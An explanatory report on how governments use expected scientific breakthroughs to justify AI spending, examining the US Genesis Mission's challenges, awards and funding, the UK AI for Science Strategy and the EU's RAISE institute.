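# Scientific breakthroughs as a rationale in government AI strategies and funding programmes

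## What is the AI-for-science argument, and where did it come from?

AI for science is the use of artificial intelligence to do or speed up research, from predicting protein shapes to running laboratory experiments with robots. Scientists have worked this way for years, but in 2025 several governments began citing the expected discoveries as a main reason for spending public money on AI. In October the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out plans for RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science. The UK government published an AI for Science Strategy on 20 November. Four days later President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme centred on the US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs 17 national laboratories and funds much of the country's physical science.

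The officials behind these programmes make much the same argument, which is that AI will make research faster, faster research will bring new medicines, cheaper energy and economic growth, and the state should therefore pay for the computers, data and people the work needs. Some companies and politicians add that the state should regulate AI lightly to avoid delaying the discoveries. The AI-for-science framing presents national AI policy chiefly as a route to scientific breakthroughs. Its critics doubt some of the promises and also object to what the framing leaves out.

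### What a policy frame is

In *Framing*, an article on political communication, Entman (1993) defined framing as picking out some aspects of an issue and making them more noticeable or memorable to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. His example was American news coverage of the cold war, in which reporters picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side.

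One sentence in the UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) contains all four parts. In the foreword, two ministers warn that if the country moves too slowly and without a unified approach, its scientific institutions "could fall behind – leapfrogged by more ambitious and agile emerging leaders". The problem is a loss of scientific rank, and the cause is slowness and poor coordination. The adjectives "ambitious" and "agile" express the moral judgement that a hesitant country lacks these virtues. The implied remedy is to move fast and together.

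The ministers could have started instead from the problem that AI tools sometimes invent results. The natural remedy would then have been more checking, and speed might have looked like part of the problem. They raise this worry only later, when they discuss research integrity and promise a framework for the safe use of "AI scientists", including biological security.

As evidence that such choices matter, Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the researchers described the option with a guaranteed outcome as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When they described the same option as 400 people dying, 22 per cent did. A frame that draws attention to one side of an issue draws it away from others, and Entman thought that what a frame omits may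 matter as much as what it includes. He also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the text's readers, a point that both critics and defenders of the science framing tend to forget.

### The argument in four links

Taken apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI speeds up scientific discovery.
2. Discovery brings better health, economic growth and national security.
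3. So the state should invest in AI.
4. So the state should not slow AI down with rules.

The opening section of Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains the first three links. The president promises faster discovery, which he says will strengthen national security, bring "energy dominance", make the workforce more productive and improve the return on taxpayer-funded research. He then directs officials to build a computing platform, gather federal datasets and choose at least twenty scientific challenges. The order does not change the rules for AI developers, though it adds a few duties for outside partners, who must pass vetting and meet cybersecurity and export-control requirements to access the platform.

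A government can accept links 1 to 3 and reject link 4, as EU officials roughly do. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) argues for public funding in terms close to Trump's, with "technological sovereignty" in place of dominance. Yet the Commission treats trustworthy AI as a European strength and plans to connect RAISE's governance to the AI Board, a body set up under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

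This is consistent, because a conclusion about money does not entail a conclusion about rules. Link 4 follows from links 1–3 only if the rules in question would slow the particular kind of AI used to make the discoveries. That depends on the rule. A duty to test the largest general-purpose models for knowledge of biological weapons hardly affects a chemist who trains a small model on crystal structures, but a strict copyright or privacy law might affect her considerably.

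Google's *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI* (February 2025) makes the clearest company case for link 4. Google asked governments to exempt scientific research and development from AI regulation until a product reaches the market. It argued that rules for finished products address the harms of deployment, and that applying them to exploratory work would delay useful technology without making anyone safer. This is a modest version of link 4. The EU's AI Act already contains such an exemption, which Google cited as a model. The ambitious version is that AI developers in general should face few binding duties because science will suffer otherwise. That version needs a much stronger premise about scientists' dependence on those developers' products.

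In Washington, the same administration has promoted AI for science and lighter regulation of AI at about the same time. A memo on the Genesis Mission by House Republican Policy Committee staff lists as background Trump's January 2025 order against Biden-era provisions that, in the staff's words, imposed "burdensome requirements" on AI. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, a law firm's note to clients, describes a technology industry that was bracing for an order against state AI laws when the Genesis order arrived instead. This overlap does not show that anyone used the case for science as a reason for lighter regulation.

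The earlier links can fail too. AI might speed up the cheap steps of research but not the expensive ones. A discovery might stall between the laboratory and the clinic. Companies might also have paid for the work anyway, in which case government funding adds little.

### Frontier models and the bodies that test them

Much of the disagreement over link 4 is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise case law and plan a chemistry experiment. Claude, GPT and Gemini are the best-known families. Narrow scientific AI serves one scientific task or field. Frontier risk is the danger that frontier models will cause severe harm, either because somebody misuses them, for example to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or because people lose control of them.

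Two government bodies examine this danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Their staff test frontier models, often before release and by agreement with the developers. They check, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network or coach a novice through dangerous laboratory work, and how easily a user can bypass its safeguards. The two governments announced these bodies as AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. Neither initially had the power to license a model or forbid its release.

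AI capabilities that help scientists can also add to frontier risk. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), an essay from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, points out that the ability to help design or carry out an experiment is "dual-use" because it can serve a poisoner as well as a vaccine researcher. The essay doubts that anyone can list all the dangerous knowledge in advance, and suggests instead measuring how much a model adds to what people could already do. Google made a similar concession in its blueprint, though it preferred controls on materials and high-level laboratories to restrictions aimed only at the model. As general-purpose models become more useful to biologists, AISI and CAISI therefore have more to test.

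### The claim that science is slowing down

The economic case for AI in science starts from a finding that has nothing to do with AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that became an *American Economic Review* article in 2020, asked how much research it takes to keep an economy growing. They began with an identity:

economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

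Growth here means growth in total factor productivity, the part of rising output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant. Under that assumption, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at the same percentage rate for ever, and a government that permanently enlarges its research workforce permanently raises its growth rate.

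The data contradict that. In the United States, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while growth stayed level or declined somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year. (Effort here is not a headcount but spending on research and other intellectual property, divided by the wages of highly educated workers.) The best-known example is computer chips. Their density doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a regularity known as Moore's Law, but by the time of the paper each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at similar rates for cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they sampled, though the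 firm data are worse.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts as an "idea" whatever raises productivity by a given percentage, so it does not show that scientists discover less than they used to. The paper acknowledges that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" It also suggests that research productivity in fields like semiconductors may have dropped so fast because so many people were working there and used up the easier ideas.

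AI's advocates adopted the finding, or at least its vocabulary. Griffin and colleagues write that breakthroughs need ever more researchers, and that the US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century without the expected progress. Google's *9 ways AI is advancing science* (2024) opens with the same slowdown before turning to the company's own systems. UK ministers report that investors are drawn to the idea that AI's most valuable use will be raising research productivity. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the mission the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

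That is an ambitious goal if "productivity" has the same meaning as in the economists' equation. If the old trend continued, research productivity would fall by about 40 per cent over ten years, so doubling it from today's level would leave it at more than three times the trend level. A continued decline of 5 per cent a year would cancel out a single doubling in roughly fourteen years, after which growth would again need either more researchers or better tools. The slowdown is a good reason to look for new ways of doing research, but it is not evidence that AI is the right one. Advocates need cases to show that.

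### What the Energy Department wanted before 2025

DOE's scientists had reached similar proposals for different reasons. Between July and October 2019, three of the department's laboratories held four "town hall" meetings with more than a thousand scientists and engineers. The resulting report, *AI for Science* (Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, 2020), used its title to mean AI methods that build models from data and use them, alone or with simulation, to advance research. Participants worried that new X-ray sources, particle accelerators and exascale supercomputers (machines that perform a billion billion calculations a second) would soon produce more data than existing equipment could store or transmit, and that the instruments had become too complex to run by fixed rules.

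The report's remedies are similar to those in the Genesis order. Neural networks would replace slow simulations and give answers orders of magnitude faster. Generative models would propose millions of candidate materials, and "self-driving" laboratories, in which software directs robots and learns from each result, would make and test them.

In September 2020 an advisory subcommittee of the US Department of Energy (2020) turned this into a request for funding. It called the combination of AI, data and supercomputing a "once in a generation opportunity" to accelerate discovery and improve international competitiveness, and recommended a ten-year programme on the scale of the department's exascale effort. It argued that the state should pay because commercial AI did not meet the needs of the laboratories, whose data are often sparse and unlabelled and whose models must respect physical laws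 and report their own uncertainty. This reasoning supports link 3 without depending on any slowdown in science, and it was a case for building specialised tools.

A second round of workshops in 2022 led to the US Department of Energy's *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). "Security" in the title reflects a new sponsor, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, one of the department's supercomputing centres, the six capabilities in the report ranged from controlling power grids and reactors to foundation models, which are large models that users can adapt to many tasks.

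Most of the Genesis Mission's parts had been proposed in writing under Trump's first administration and then under Biden's, well before link 4 became actively disputed. This history counts against the suspicion that somebody invented the science case in 2025 as cover for deregulation. The laboratories did have a stake in the argument, because they were proposing a large programme that they would run.

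### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

AlphaFold gave the AI-for-science argument the famous success that the DOE reports lacked. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what it does in the body depends on that shape. According to Griffin and colleagues, finding a single structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the structure from the sequence, and a free public database now holds 200 million of its predictions. In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, alongside David Baker, who won for designing new proteins.

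Entman noted that writers can make a point more salient by tying it to a familiar symbol. The European and UK strategies both use AlphaFold, which earned Hassabis and Jumper a Nobel Prize, in this way. The European Commission uses it to show the value of European data, mentioning AlphaFold in the first paragraph of its strategy and immediately adding that it relied on high-quality data from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. The UK strategy's foreword uses it as evidence of British genius, placing Hassabis and Jumper at the end of a line that runs from the laws of motion and natural selection through Turing, Babbage and Lovelace. Trump's order doesn't mention AlphaFold and instead invokes the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, out of which the DOE laboratories grew.

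AlphaFold supports link 1 by showing that AI can do in moments what used to take a skilled team years, on a problem biologists cared about. It is much weaker evidence of how many other problems are like that. Google DeepMind's researchers look for problems with a huge space of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. Protein structure had all three, and its data included decades of experimental results that publicly funded scientists had deposited in a shared archive. Many scientific questions have none of these three features, and Griffin and colleagues themselves complain of a chronic lack of data on most of the natural and social world.

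AlphaFold is also narrow scientific AI, so a minister can soundly cite it in favour of building laboratories' own specialised models. It does not support leaving frontier models unregulated, unless the minister can show that the next such breakthrough will come from a general-purpose model.

### The companies make the case

About six weeks after the Nobel announcement, Google DeepMind and the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, brought scientists, policymakers and executives together in London for Google's *The AI for Science Forum* (2024). Sample's *AI could herald 'a golden age'* (2024) reported that Hassabis told the meeting to expect "a new golden age" if all went well, but warned that AI was "not a magic bullet". The same month, Griffin and colleagues published their essay for people who make science policy and decide on funding. They argued that science, and AI's potential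 to accelerate it, should be a top priority for any government, and observed that no country yet had a comprehensive strategy.

The paper makes four proposals: a public list of the most important problems suited to AI, with a global fund behind it; a network of "observatories" to find and fill gaps in scientific data; AI training for every postgraduate science student; and research into how scientists actually use AI. None concerns AI regulation. It mentions the AI safety institutes with approval, as a source of foresight that science policy should copy. On this evidence, the most developed company statement of the argument stops at link 3, and Google added its request for an exemption only in the blueprint three months later.

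The essay does show how a focus on science narrows the range of risks considered. Its chapter on risks covers scientific creativity, reliability, understanding, equity and the environment. Biological weapons get a paragraph elsewhere, under the ingredients of a good research project, and loss of control is not among the five risks. Readers of a paper on science policy may find that reasonable. It becomes a problem only if people treat such papers as covering AI policy as a whole.

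In a May 2025 correction, the essay dropped its reference to a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in materials research, which had since been discredited, and called the episode a reminder to be sceptical of big claims. The episode is also a warning about how eagerly people took up early evidence for link 1.

The companies' case may have shaped what governments did, but the evidence shows only contact and a shared vocabulary. The order of events fits: Griffin and colleagues asked for national strategies in November 2024, and a year later there were three. Among the dozens of people they thank for interviews or comments is Matt Clifford, who went on to write the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Kohli, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the essay, made the case for science and growth to British politicians in the magazine PoliticsHome. *Trump Administration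 Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, announcing a "new golden era of American discovery". This echoes the essay's wording, but golden ages are a stock phrase of the Trump administration, so the similarity may mean nothing. In the American case, at least, DOE's own reports are the likelier source.

Science is among the most popular uses of AI, which gave the companies another reason to like the theme. In a survey that Google commissioned from the pollster Ipsos, 72 per cent of respondents around the world expected AI to be good for science and 71 per cent for medicine, against 57 per cent for cybersecurity. But people who approve of the goal may not trust the results. The European Commission cites a poll in which only 38 per cent of Europeans trusted scientific discoveries made with AI.

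### A wider circle of governments

Governments outside the West make the argument too. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, before any of the three programmes described here. The plan lists six fields for the spread of AI and puts science and technology first, ahead of industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Under that heading, it calls for large scientific models, shared datasets and research facilities upgraded with AI. But the plan's headline targets are for the share of people and firms using AI devices and agents, so science is first on the list without being the main purpose. The European Commission points to an earlier programme from China's science ministry, dating from March 2023, and counts Japan among the countries investing heavily.

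Governments also cite one another's programmes to justify new ones, whether or not any of them has yet produced a discovery. The Commission justifies RAISE partly by pointing to spending in the US, China, Japan and the UK, and adds that Europe has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75 per cent for the US. British ministers say they must follow the US and the EU, and Trump speaks of a race.

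| Programme | Date | Lead body | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | Order signed 24 November 2025 | Department of Energy | Double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade | US Department of Energy |
| AI for Science Strategy (UK) | Published 20 November 2025 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Develop frontier capability in AI-driven science and keep the UK's position of scientific leadership | UK government |
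| RAISE (EU) | Strategy 8 October 2025; pilot launched November 2025 | European Commission | Pool computing power, data, talent and funding, both to advance AI and to spread its use in science | European Commission |

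## How does the US Genesis Mission work, and who pays for it?

President Trump established the Genesis Mission through Executive Order 14363, which he signed on 24 November 2025. An executive order can tell federal agencies what to work on, but only Congress can fund that work. This order came without a budget, and the officials in charge have spent much of the time since looking for one.

### What Trump ordered

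Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison is generous, because the Manhattan Project had one goal and Genesis has 26, as the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, pointed out in the summer of 2026. The finances differ too. The order, as published in the Federal Register, uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" or a close variant seven times. The only cost it assigns to anyone is that of its own publication, which DOE must pay.

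Two officials share leadership of the mission. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, carries it out inside his department and may appoint someone to run it day to day, a role held by Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sets the general direction and brings in other agencies.

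DOE also reorganised in November 2025. According to McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, Gil took charge of the Office of Science and four other offices, including new ones for fusion and for AI and quantum technology. He therefore runs both Genesis and the office whose regular budget has paid for much of it.

### The platform

Trump's main instruction to DOE was to build the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect supercomputers, datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories that mostly operate separately today. To find a substitute for a scarce mineral, for example, researchers would use one of the department's supercomputers to train a model on federal data about known compounds. The model would propose new compounds, and simulation software would discard the unstable ones. A robotic laboratory would then make and measure the most promising candidates, and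 the researchers would add the results to the training data for another round. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would manage the sequence.

Several of the parts already exist. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president, mentions the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic materials automatically, and Polybot at Argonne National Laboratory, a modular robot system for studying materials. Connecting such parts is harder. Kratsios writes that scientists who try to automate their work can spend months getting instruments to communicate, partly because manufacturers use proprietary data formats.

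The datasets also need preparation. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the department would have to do this "discipline by discipline and field by field". Almost a year later, he still saw "a huge amount of effort" ahead, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

Trump gave DOE a series of deadlines, counted from the day he signed.

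| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Propose at least 20 national challenges for AI to address |
| 90 days (22 February) | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| 120 days (24 March) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days (22 July) | Review the robotic laboratories at federal research sites |
| 270 days (21 August) | Seek to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one challenge |
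| One year (24 November) | Send the president the first annual report |

The deadlines for lists and plans are stricter than those for results. Wright was required only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability on a single challenge by August, if funding was available. According to Wilkinson, DOE unveiled a platform within the year. The annual report requirement is more demanding, because the report must cover measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes.

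The security rules mainly control access, to protect government data and technology from theft. DOE must protect classified information, check its supply chains and follow federal cybersecurity standards. It must also vet outside users and settle who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments. The order does not require anyone to test the platform's models for dangerous capabilities.

### The race with China

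In the order, Trump placed America "in a race for global technology dominance" but did not name a rival. Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that AI models could speed up some work by factors of 100 to 10,000, and that an adversary that adopted them first would be "1,000x better", not just 10 per cent (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Gil named China and warned of "strategic surprise" at a Washington think tank in April 2026.

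Gil's thousandfold advantage holds only if a faster calculation speeds up the whole project by the same factor. If calculation takes up half of a project's time, a model that does it a thousand times faster cuts the total only by about half, because the experiments take as long as before. Kratsios similarly writes in his report that cells divide at their own rate and that no amount of intelligence can supply missing observations.

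There is better evidence for a more modest worry about China's progress. IFP notes that China recently built the world's most powerful conventional supercomputer, which runs on ordinary microprocessors rather than the graphics chips used for AI. Kratsios lists China, along with Canada, among the countries moving fast on autonomous laboratories. It is less clear how the United States should respond. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University whom Liu quotes, thinks the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most widely through its research and industry, which requires skills, infrastructure and ties between universities and companies. Gil's plan to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI fits that view, but large cuts to university research conflict with it.

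The rivalry is also an argument for a bigger budget. When Gil spoke in April, Congress was about to review the administration's 2027 budget request, and he complained that the government had too few AI supercomputers.

### Twenty-six challenges

DOE published its list of 26 challenges on 12 February 2026 (Zhang, 2026). IFP says the department drew them largely from projects already under way at the national laboratories. IFP also sorted the challenges by purpose. Eight seek advances in basic science, such as a model that learns from both particle collisions and surveys of the cosmos. Seven aim to cut costs, six concern national security and three concern manufacturing. The last two are about building better data centres and digitising eighty years of paper records on nuclear research.

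Fewer than a third of the challenges are mainly about basic discovery. IFP concluded that Genesis is an attempt to bring AI into everything the department does, including permits and paperwork. One challenge is to halve the time staff at hazardous nuclear sites spend on planning and documentation. Another is to at least double the speed at which companies can design, license and build reactors, and to cut operating costs by more than half. These may be good uses of public money, and their targets are clearer than those of most of the basic science challenges. But they are improvements in engineering and administration, which people leave out when they defend Genesis by citing only cures and discoveries.

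Two of the February challenges are about producing nuclear weapons. In one, DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) would build a computer model of its whole production system to shorten the time between designing a new weapon and making it. In the other, AI would help find and certify materials for the nuclear arsenal faster. Further challenges involve detecting nuclear threats and tracing nuclear material to its source.

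In July 2026 the administration announced a second list, which covers the whole government. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) names eighteen challenges. Health comes first, with projects on chronic disease, childhood cancer, drug discovery and the care of veterans. For childhood cancer, the health department would supply patient data and clinical expertise, and DOE would use its supercomputers to train models on hundreds of rare subtypes. Later in the list, the NNSA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) commit to speeding up the design, testing and certification of "conventional and nuclear weapon components".

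The weapons work appears openly in the official lists, and DOE has always been responsible for nuclear weapons. The lists still matter for judging the science argument, because someone persuaded by the prospect of a cancer cure is also being asked to pay for faster weapons production, which needs its own justification.

IFP would like DOE to choose a few priorities, set numerical targets for them and report on progress. It expects resistance because the laboratories are in different states and members of Congress will defend those in their own. This may explain why the mission has so many goals, even though it is modelled on a project that had one.

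### Following the awards

On 10 December 2025, sixteen days after the order, DOE announced the first $320 million in awards, mostly to its own laboratories. According to Zhang, $30 million went to Argonne for a consortium that builds AI models for several fields of science and engineering. Another $40 million went to four laboratories for the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data for outside researchers. Kratsios counts fourteen projects on robotics, automated laboratories and the control of large experiments. The awards came quickly because, as Zhang found, DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024, under the previous administration. The announcement therefore mixed new work with plans that predated Genesis.

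In March 2026 the department invited teams from laboratories, universities and companies to compete for $293 million. Phase I awards would pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards would pay $6 million to $15 million over three years. A Phase II team had to include a national laboratory, a company and a university or other non-profit body, any of which could lead. Applications closed on 28 April. The goals were still not quite settled, since the call listed 21 priority areas that, according to IFP, only partly matched the 26 challenges.

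On 22 July, the Department of Energy selected 278 projects from what it called the largest response to any funding opportunity in its history. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. It also states that selection is not a commitment to pay, because the department must still negotiate each award and can withdraw.

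The largest of the July projects is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and more safely and make them cheaper to run. Its funding is four times the maximum an ordinary Phase II team could receive.

A further round on 8 October awarded $159 million to twelve Phase II projects, plus six in Phase I. By then federal agencies had orders to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the new term throughout. The department gives the first year's total as 297 projects, although the 278 earlier projects and these 18 add up to 296.

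Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads one of the October projects. It will build a "digital twin" of SPARC, its demonstration fusion machine. The twin is a computer model that copies SPARC's behaviour, so engineers can test settings on it before they risk the hardware. The AI is useful even if it leads to no discoveries in physics, because running an experimental fusion device is difficult and expensive.

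A team led by the University of California San Diego will expand the existing database of RNA structures fivefold to give future AI models more training data. RNA molecules fold into shapes, as proteins do, and biologists who could predict those shapes might be able to design hardier crops and more useful microbes. But they have worked out far fewer structures for RNA than for the proteins that AlphaFold learned from. The state has reason to fund this kind of work because a shared database benefits everyone in the field and no single company has much incentive to build it.

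Lawrence Berkeley leads a third project, which will create a shared system that several laboratories can use to design and run particle accelerators with less human control. The project is meant to address a concern that scientists raised at the department's 2019 workshops.

The projects would together cost about $360 million, well above the $293 million in the call, even if all but the thirteen with known budgets received the smallest Phase I award. DOE may have found more money, or it may be counting on future budgets for the later years of the longer projects. In the second case, some of the research would depend on money that Congress has not yet approved.

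### How much of the money is new?

Announcements about Genesis mix awards, budget requests and pledges from other agencies, so adding the amounts together would be a mistake. The table separates the main ones by origin.

| Sum | Purpose | Origin or status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $265 million | AI work at DOE ($150 million) and the NNSA ($115 million) | Budget law of July 2025 | Zhang |
| $613 million | Awards of December 2025 and call of March 2026 | Mostly regular DOE budgets, partly the July 2025 law | IFP |
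| More than $5 billion | Commitments by over 15 agencies | NSF, NASA and other agencies | White House |
| $1.2 billion | DOE's AI and quantum office in 2027 | Requested by the White House, rejected by both chambers | Wilkinson |
| About $468 million | Genesis work at three DOE offices in 2027 | Ceiling in a Senate committee's draft | Wilkinson |

According to IFP, which gives the clearest account of the early awards, most of the money came from DOE's regular annual appropriations, including funds the Office of Science was already spending on similar work, and from a budget that the laboratories can use for research of their own choosing. The rest came from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law of July 2025. Even if all $265 million from that law went into these awards, it would cover only about 43 per cent of the $613 million. The true share is probably lower, since the NNSA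 has its own AI work to fund. Congress passed the law four months before Genesis existed, so members were voting for AI in science rather than for this particular mission.

The amounts are modest by the standards of American research. The Office of Science spends around $8 billion a year, and the 17 laboratories together receive about $20 billion. A programme of $613 million, some of it spread over three years, can make marginal changes to those institutions' work but is too small to fund an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

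It is unclear what the $5 billion announced in July 2026 includes. The White House describes it as "Federal commitments" from more than fifteen agencies, which will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities. The announcement does not break the total down by agency or challenge, or give the period over which the agencies will spend the money. It is also unclear whether the total includes the value of data and buildings the government already owns.

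On the day of the Genesis summit, Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other federal agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). He also said at the hearing that total federal funding for research was set to fall in 2027. This suggests that the $5 billion pledge is mainly a decision about how agencies will use money they have or expect to get.

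Only part of the $5 billion can be matched to known programmes. DOE's awards and its March call account for $613 million, if the White House counted them. Kratsios's report also mentions an initial $380 million from the NSF for "programmable cloud labs", robotic laboratories that scientists can operate over the internet, though he describes this as a parallel effort. Together these come to just under $1 billion. Neither the announcement nor the report lists programmes and amounts for the remaining four-fifths or more.

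Some support comes from outside the federal budget. Companies have pledged computing time, access to models and other help that officials value at $2.5 billion. According to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking organisation for government contractors, DOE and two Japanese ministries announced a $1 billion joint research effort in June 2026, which will begin with AI-run laboratory systems.

### What Congress has done

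For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support the mission and build new AI supercomputers. It did not ask for a separate Genesis budget. A House subcommittee left the office out of its bill, and by late November both chambers had rejected the $1.2 billion request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft instead set a ceiling of about $468 million on Genesis work at three DOE offices. If the ceiling survives in the final law, it would limit how much of their budgets those offices can devote to Genesis, rather than simply provide money for it.

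Neither chamber of Congress appears hostile to Genesis. Both parties have long supported AI research at the laboratories, and the Biden administration proposed a similar programme, FASST, which never got past planning. Deborah Ross, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, welcomed Genesis at the December 2025 hearing but attacked the Trump administration for cancelling grants and dismissing scientists. IFP thinks members of Congress want a clearer idea of what the money would buy, at a time when the deficit makes it hard to win support for any new programme.

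In November 2026, Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he had no bigger priority than Congress. DOE was then operating at 2026 spending levels under a temporary law due to expire on 11 December.

The same budget request would cut the NSF, the main federal funder of basic research at universities, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That $4.8 billion cut is almost as large as the total that the agencies, including the NSF, have pledged to Genesis. Asad Ramzanali, who worked in the White House science office under Biden, told Liu that the March call for projects was good but could not replace the NSF, which had for decades supported the research behind modern AI. An NSF representative replied that the two agencies' work was complementary.

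The cut is still a proposal. Congress kept the NSF's budget at about $8.8 billion in 2026, and as of late November it had yet to decide science spending for 2027, which it was due to take up in the session after the midterm elections. But Congress's approval does not guarantee that researchers receive the money. In July, members of the House committee asked Kratsios about delays to nearly $1 billion in NSF grants and about large gaps between planned and actual spending in 2026. He said he did not know the details.

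Evidence of harm to AI research itself is weaker. Liu cites a computer science department at the University of North Carolina that limited its recruitment of graduate researchers for lack of funds. But the limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so neither Genesis nor the proposed cut can have caused it.

### Has Genesis taken money from other research?

Much of the funding comes from regular budgets, so scientists have reason to ask what it would otherwise have paid for. Donovan (2026), in *OSTP Vision for Science is a ‘Golden Age’ for Corporations*, accuses DOE of redirecting money from existing projects, including work on the next generation of research facilities. Scientists told him they now had to justify every project in terms of Genesis to get it funded. He does not name the scientists or the projects. Donovan used to work in the White House science office and now directs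 policy at the foundation of Stand Up for Science, a group that campaigns against the administration's research cuts.

Gil "pushed back on reports" that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

Some of this dispute may be about what counts as diversion. If a laboratory was already training a model to control a particle accelerator and now calls the project part of Genesis, nobody has lost anything. IFP found that most of the challenges grew out of existing projects, which suggests that this has happened often. But if a chemist with no use for AI loses a renewal that she would have won two years ago, Genesis has diverted money from her work, even though the total for chemistry may look the same. Donovan's scientists could also be describing a middle case, in which the work continues but researchers add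 AI to their applications to please the funder.

There is good evidence that Genesis draws on existing budgets, but only anonymous testimony about who has lost out as a result. Settling the question would require comparing DOE's spending on each programme, and the applications it rejected, before and after November 2025. The risk of such losses will grow if Congress keeps the department's total budget flat while Gil tries to expand the mission.

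### "Science: A New Golden Age"

On 21 July 2026, the day before the $5 billion announcement, Kratsios published his report to the president. He modelled it on *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report by the engineer and presidential adviser Vannevar Bush that led to the creation of the NSF. Kratsios argues that the system Bush designed is outdated. Researchers spend nearly half their working hours on administration, and major discoveries have slowed despite larger budgets. Companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and universities combined.

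He wants the government to fund individual scientists and new kinds of research organisation, and to experiment with faster and riskier grants. He also wants it to connect discovery with manufacturing and prepare science for AI. On AI, he asks Congress and the agencies to "fully fund and expand" Genesis, invest in autonomous laboratories and build systems that check scientific results automatically. In a section on "permissionless innovation", he calls for lighter rules on new technology, but the reforms he wants to extend are in nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and drones.

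Kratsios warns that science as a whole may not advance even if every scientist gains from using AI. He compares the risk to a century of American forest policy, in which putting out small fires let dead wood build up and fuel much larger ones. In the same way, AI could help each researcher produce more papers and grant applications until nobody can tell which results are true. He points out that many published findings already fail when other scientists repeat the work, and that an AI system trained on them would learn the errors. He proposes spending money on checking results as well as producing them.

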